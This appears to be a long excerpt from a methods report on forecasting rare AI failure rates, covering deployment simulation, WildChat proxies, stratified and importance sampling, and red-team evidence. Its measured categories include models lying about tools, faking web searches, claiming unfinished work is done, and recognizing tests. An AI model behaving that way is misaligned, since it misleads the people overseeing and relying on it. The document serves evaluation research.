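A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the failure rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

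The gap of 12 to 7 is limited evidence that simulation predicts better, because the methods disagreed on only five of the 13 cases. Simulation was right in all five, which would happen one time in 32 if the methods were equally good and the cases independent. In the other eight cases, both methods were right seven times and wrong once, when they predicted a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2. Three of the five disagreements concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts recorded no failures for any model and the scoring counted the resulting tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with preregistered forecasts.

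### Predicting the rates themselves

Predicted and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
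| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

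The correlation is high mostly because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both. The preregistered test found no support for the claim that the forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates (p = 0.66).

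Simulation had a smaller error than GPT-5.2's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. It correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, and in those 11, GPT-5.2's rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold by definition.

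The overall test also gives little information about rare harms. It scores each forecast by how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right, then averages the scores across categories. Common failures dominate that average, and fabricated facts affected the result about 700 times as much as self-harm did.

The evidence that simulation beats Challenging Prompts at predicting rates is somewhat better, but it depends on which version of the analysis one uses:

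| Version of the analysis | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved simulation, before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues found the errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their own method look worse. They say readers should not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation of the hypothesis.

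### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old prompts differ from the new ones, or because the replay differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

| Compared rates for GPT-5.4 | What differs |
|---|---|
| Replay of GPT-5.2's conversations and replay of GPT-5.4's conversations | Prompts |
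| Replay of GPT-5.4's conversations and its real responses | Replay environment |
| Replay of GPT-5.2's conversations and its real responses | Both |

The two errors multiply together, so they can cancel out. If the older prompts doubled a rate and the replay environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking (21/2.5 = 8.4). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

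The 2.5-fold figure reflects some of the ways a new model changes its own traffic, because GPT-5.4's conversations contain its earlier answers and users' reactions to them, and GPT-5.2's conversations contain neither. But the figure comes from one pair of similar models released a few months apart.

Tool calls are harder to replay than text because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's employee coding sessions with the same model and simulated tools, and found failure rates just about within the error bars of the real ones.

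A later simulation shows that the environment can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, even when every prompt is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap between the replays and the original traffic.

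This awareness does not seem to explain the main result, that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behavior than Sol (34 versus 73). When OpenAI removed tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and this comparison can't detect that.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

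Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT traffic and don't know the previous model's failure rates. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024 could stand in for private data. They replayed 100,000 of them through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic, a statistically significant difference. WildChat was much worse for comparing models. Estimates based on it correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They can therefore show roughly how common a failure is, but they are a weak guide to whether a new model is an improvement.

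Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models by adding GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model. They used 19 categories and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within about 11-fold of the rate in production. Their average errors are larger than those in the original paper, and they attribute such differences to the additional models:

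| Average error in misalignment categories | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Grader does not see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so the second row is closer to their situation.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories than in the others. These six relate to agentic use, where a model carries out tasks with tools, and include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average, because the same six make up most of the eight misalignment categories behind that average. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, in which case a few very large errors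 could account for the higher one.

The pattern makes sense because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. About 67% of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

### Poor matches that predict and good matches that do not

Neither WildChat study reports a goodness-of-fit test, but WildChat would almost certainly fail one against current ChatGPT traffic. Its prompts are two to three years old and come from a different group of users, and with a sample of 100,000, a test could detect much smaller differences than these. WildChat still predicted most failure rates to within a factor of three.

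The total variation inequality allows for this because it describes the worst case, in which the model fails on exactly the prompts the set lacks. Many kinds of prompt, including old ones, can provoke harassment or a made-up fact, but a model can lie about its tools only when it has tools to use. A mismatch matters most when the missing prompts are the ones that cause the failure, and a goodness-of-fit test can't show whether they are, because it doesn't use the model's responses.

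Sheahan and Carroll give another example of very different prompts leading to similar conclusions. They had a model judge the responses of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They suggest that both methods may reflect how safe a model is in general, or that common, ordinary failures may drive Petri's overall scores. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

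The calculator hacking forecast, by contrast, was off by a factor of 21 even though its replayed prompts were random draws from real traffic, which would pass a valid test against that traffic about 95% of the time. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations instead would have made the match exact, but it could have reduced the error by a factor of 2.5 at most. The rest of the error came from the replay environment, which no comparison of prompts can measure.

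### Checking the forecast after release

The final step of deployment simulation tests the forecast of how often the model will fail, which is what developers care about. This test takes far less data than certifying a tiny total variation distance. In 700,000 responses, calculator hacking would occur about 12 times at the forecast rate but about 246 times at the actual rate, an error a developer would notice immediately. In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

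These checks can miss failures because the same graders produce both the forecast and the final rate. If the graders overlook a kind of failure, the two numbers can agree while both are too low. Some graders rely on the model's written reasoning and would miss deception that the model didn't write down. The checks also come after release, when users may already have been harmed, but they can improve confidence in the next forecast if the next model, its tools and its users are similar enough.

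OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits. Simulation can't replace the others, partly because its samples are too small to reliably include rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of a million conversations, or in a check of the same size after release.

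## Sampling rare harmful requests on purpose

To learn how a model handles rare harmful requests, a developer should collect far more of them than a random sample would contain, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. A random sample of 2,000 prompts from the eight-category example has about a 13.5% chance of containing no harmful requests. A set of 1,000 real requests about biological weapons would fail any reasonable goodness-of-fit test against traffic, but it can estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once per million prompts as precisely as 20 million random prompts could. This only works for kinds of requests that already appear in traffic. Adversarial testing can find failures on new attacks, but it can't show how often those failures will occur.

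### Coverage and representativeness

The phrase "representative sample" has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, contrast two of them. In a miniature, every group has the same share as in the population. Coverage requires at least one member of every relevant group, in any proportion. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) finds a similar ambiguity in machine learning, where "representative data" can mean either data that matches the population's proportions or enough data on every group to make accurate predictions.

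Goodness-of-fit tests check whether an evaluation set could be a random sample of deployment traffic. A set of 2,000 prompts can't match the proportions of traffic exactly and also cover biological weapons, because a proportional share would be 0.1 prompts on that subject.

Survey researchers often handle this by sampling for coverage and then weighting the results to restore the proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a US study of suicide attempts that drew on a survey with extra Black, Hispanic and young adult respondents. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the civilian population. A developer can sample and weight harmful requests in the same way, but needs more than one prompt per category to measure a failure rate.

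### What zero failures can show

Safety evaluations often end with no failures at all. The arithmetic is then the same as for a direct count that finds no prompts in a category, with the failure rate *p* in place of the share. After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the 95% upper limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, where zero failures in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so zero failures gives a limit of 0.14%.

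These limits are too high for rare failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behavior with a probability of one in a million can still occur thousands of times a day.

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer is choosing between two hypotheses, that the model fails at some worrying rate or that it fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of zero failures under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

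[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

| Worrying failure rate | Clean prompts needed to rule it out with 5% error | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.97 | 46,049 |
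| 0.001% | 299,572 | 0.997 | 460,514 |

If a developer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, 520 clean prompts would lower the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to 7% when that rate is 1%, to 44% when it is 0.1%, and to barely below 50% when it is 0.01%. A clean result is weaker evidence against rarer failures because they would probably not have appeared anyway.

A single failure can also be evidence for or against a worrying failure rate, depending on how high that rate is. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts raises the probability that the model has that rate from 50% to about 61%. If the worrying rate is 1%, the same result lowers the probability to about 13%, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average.

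The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the table suggests if the prompts were written from shared templates. It also assumes that the same scoring rule applies throughout, because a stricter grader would count more responses as failures and change the rate being tested. The likelihood ratios also depend on using half the worrying rate as the alternative.

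Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can give useful evidence of safety below a certain failure rate. If the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%, a clean result on at most 100,000 prompts can't halve its odds. This boundary depends on the sample size, and would be about 0.0002% with the 700,000 responses that Williams and colleagues sampled.

Detecting a failure also depends on which prompts the developer uses. If a model fails on 2% of biological weapons prompts and those prompts make up 0.005% of traffic, it fails this way once per million random prompts, a rate far below Kaur's boundary. If the developer tests only biological weapons prompts, the failure rate is 2%, and a few hundred prompts are enough to detect it.

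### Stratified sampling with weights

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. For biological weapons, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run a filter over a large pool of traffic, and have people read the flagged prompts to confirm which ones are about biological weapons.
2. Draw 1,000 of the confirmed prompts at random.
3. Run the new model on them and count the failures. Suppose there are 20, a failure rate of 2%.
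4. Multiply by the category's share of traffic: 0.02 × 0.00005 = 0.000001, or one failure per million prompts.

The standard error of the 2% rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. Multiplying this by the share gives a standard error of 0.22 failures per million, which is 22% of the estimate.

To get the same relative precision from uniform sampling, the developer would need to see about 20 failures, which takes about 20 million prompts. Only about 1,000 of those would be biological weapons prompts, and the rest would provide no information about this failure. With stratified sampling, the developer still has to search about 20 million prompts to find the 1,000, but runs the new model and grades its responses only on those 1,000. A service with a billion prompts a day receives 20 million in about half an hour.

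Zero failures would also be more informative in this design. If the model passed all 1,000 prompts, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate on the subject, or 0.15 failures per million prompts of traffic. A uniform sample would need 20 million prompts without a failure to give the same limit.

To estimate the failure rate over all traffic, the developer also needs samples from the other categories. The estimate is the sum of each category's share of traffic times its failure rate. Its error is smallest when each category's sample is proportional to its share times √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is its failure rate. In the earlier example of a model that fails on 20% of harmful prompts and 0.01% of others, this rule gives harmful prompts about 4% of the set, or 77 prompts out of 2,000. That is nearly 40 times their share of traffic, but too few to measure each kind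 of harm separately. A developer who considers one biological weapons failure much worse than a made-up fact would want hundreds of prompts on biological weapons, even though this makes the estimate of the overall rate slightly less precise.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation could estimate very rare risks by using stratified sampling with a correction for bias.

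### What the weights depend on

The accuracy of the estimate of one failure per million depends on the accuracy of the share of prompts about biological weapons used to calculate it. If that share comes from a separate reference sample of a million prompts, with about 50 on biological weapons, the estimate's standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.26 per million. If one account sent 40 of those 50, as in the earlier example, the standard error rises to about 0.83, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the share.

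The developer must also know each prompt's chance of selection. If prompt *i* had probability *π<sub>i</sub>* of entering the sample, it gets a weight of 1/*π<sub>i</sub>*, and the estimated failure rate for a pool of *N* prompts is

(sum of 1/*π<sub>i</sub>* over all failures in the sample) / *N*.

A prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection represents a thousand prompts in the pool. If staff pick the prompts that look most interesting, nobody knows the selection probabilities, so no weighting can recover a rate for the pool.

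The hardest condition to meet is that the filter must miss few relevant requests. Suppose it misses 10% of biological weapons prompts because their wording disguises the subject. The same wording may also make the model more likely to fail. If the model fails on 30% of the missed prompts and 2% of the rest, the true rate is 2.4 failures per million, but a developer who sampled only flagged prompts would report about 1.

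To measure rule-breaking content at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to choose which items to label, but add a small constant to every score so that even items with very low scores can be selected. The score never counts as a label, and each item's weight corrects for its selection probability. If the score becomes less accurate over time, this typically widens the confidence interval without biasing the estimate. The system has run daily for over a year.

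Giving unflagged prompts a small chance of selection removes the bias on average, but the estimate from a single sample can still be badly wrong. Suppose a pool of 20 million prompts contains 1,000 about biological weapons, and the filter flags 900 of them. The developer reads every flagged prompt and a random one in 1,000 of the rest. About 90% of the time, the random sample will include none of the 100 missed prompts, and the estimated total will be 900. If it includes one, that prompt gets a weight of 1,000 and the estimate jumps to 1,900.

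Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A sample of 900 prompts with a weight of 1 and one prompt with a weight of 1,000 has an effective sample size of only 3.6.

Checking the filter directly also requires a lot of reading. If the developer reads 20,000 unflagged prompts and finds none about biological weapons, then by the rule of three, missed prompts could still make up as much as 0.015% of the unflagged traffic, three times the assumed share of the whole category. To lower that bound to 0.0005%, a tenth of the assumed share, the developer would have to read 600,000 unflagged prompts and find none. A second filter that works differently can reduce the reading, provided the two filters don't miss the same prompts.

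### Importance sampling

Failures can be rare even on harmful prompts. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by its true probability divided by its probability under the new distribution.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this approach on math word problems built from templates whose names and numbers can change. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take 10 million uniform samples. But failures cluster around certain values. On one template, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their algorithm starts with uniform sampling, shifts toward values that have produced failures, and weights the results. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform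 sampling for the same precision.

This approach is harder to apply to harmful requests. The algorithm needs failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few. Every problem that could cause a failure must also have some chance of being selected, which they ensure by mixing in uniform samples. They also knew the probability of every problem because they had defined the distribution themselves. Nobody knows how likely a newly written prompt is to appear in traffic, so a developer can weight prompts drawn from logs but not invented ones.

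Responses are easier to weight than prompts, because anyone with access to a model's internals can calculate how likely it is to produce any given response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activations. They sample responses to a fixed prompt from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model. With 500 samples, the method can estimate harmful-response rates of around one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

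Their results show that testing one response per prompt can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% after an ordinary paraphrase. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the contrast shows that a precise rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for a whole category. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to average over the wordings users send, weighted by how often they send them. The method also requires access to the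 model's weights and an accurate automated judge.

Two other methods focus on rare responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* shifts computation toward promising partial responses as the model writes them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of responses far too rare for direct sampling to find, but leaves variation in user prompts to later work.

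Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead. Their method breaks a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If one in ten prompts reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, four stages give a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs only the model's responses, and as few as 200 of them. But the prompts are generated by a mathematical procedure for combining tokens (fragments of text), and the failures studied were excessively long or repetitive responses. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities do not estimate how common a behavior is in deployment.

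### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Researchers at Anthropic tried to forecast failures rarer than any in their test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behavior in question. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each of several hundred prompts.
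2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes tested, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time and too low about a third of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

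The forecasts depend on test prompts and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution, and ten points is a small number for fitting a line. The method is also unlikely to account for a category that is missing from the test set. A random sample of 900 prompts from the example would have about a 4% chance of containing a biological weapons prompt, while a sample of 90,000 would contain four or five on average. The ten highest scores would therefore usually come from other subjects, and the line might not apply to biological weapons. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by generating separate prompts for each of 19 substances. A developer could likewise stratify by category first, then extrapolate within each one.

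### Attacks that past traffic does not contain

The most serious objection to all these methods is that past traffic may not contain the attacks that matter most. A new jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, doesn't appear in traffic until someone uses it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even stratified sampling would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old prompts don't reveal.

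Adversarial testing can find some of these failures because testers can invent attacks and adapt them to the model's answers. One reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, even if many other tests find no problem.

Failed attacks can also be strong evidence of safety. In an invented example from Kaur, a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the same team would also break the safe model 85% of the time, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

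To interpret a failed attack, the developer must therefore know how often the team succeeds against unsafe models and how often it succeeds against safe ones. The developer can measure the first rate by testing the team on a model known to be unsafe, but the second is harder to estimate. A hundred attempts that build on each other count as only one trial.

None of this gives a failure rate in deployment, because testers choose attacks for their chance of success, not in proportion to their use. For OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, figures from Williams and colleagues show that no single factor converts GPT-5.4's results into production rates:

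| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 production responses | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures can find some that are too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking among the wrong kinds of attack. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

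A developer can still use an attack's success rate to forecast failures for an assumed rate of use. If a jailbreak works 60% of the time and one prompt in 10 million uses it, it will cause 0.06 failures per million prompts. If someone posts it online and its use rises to one prompt in 100,000, it will cause 6 per million. Testers can measure the 60%, but how often people will use the jailbreak depends on events after release.
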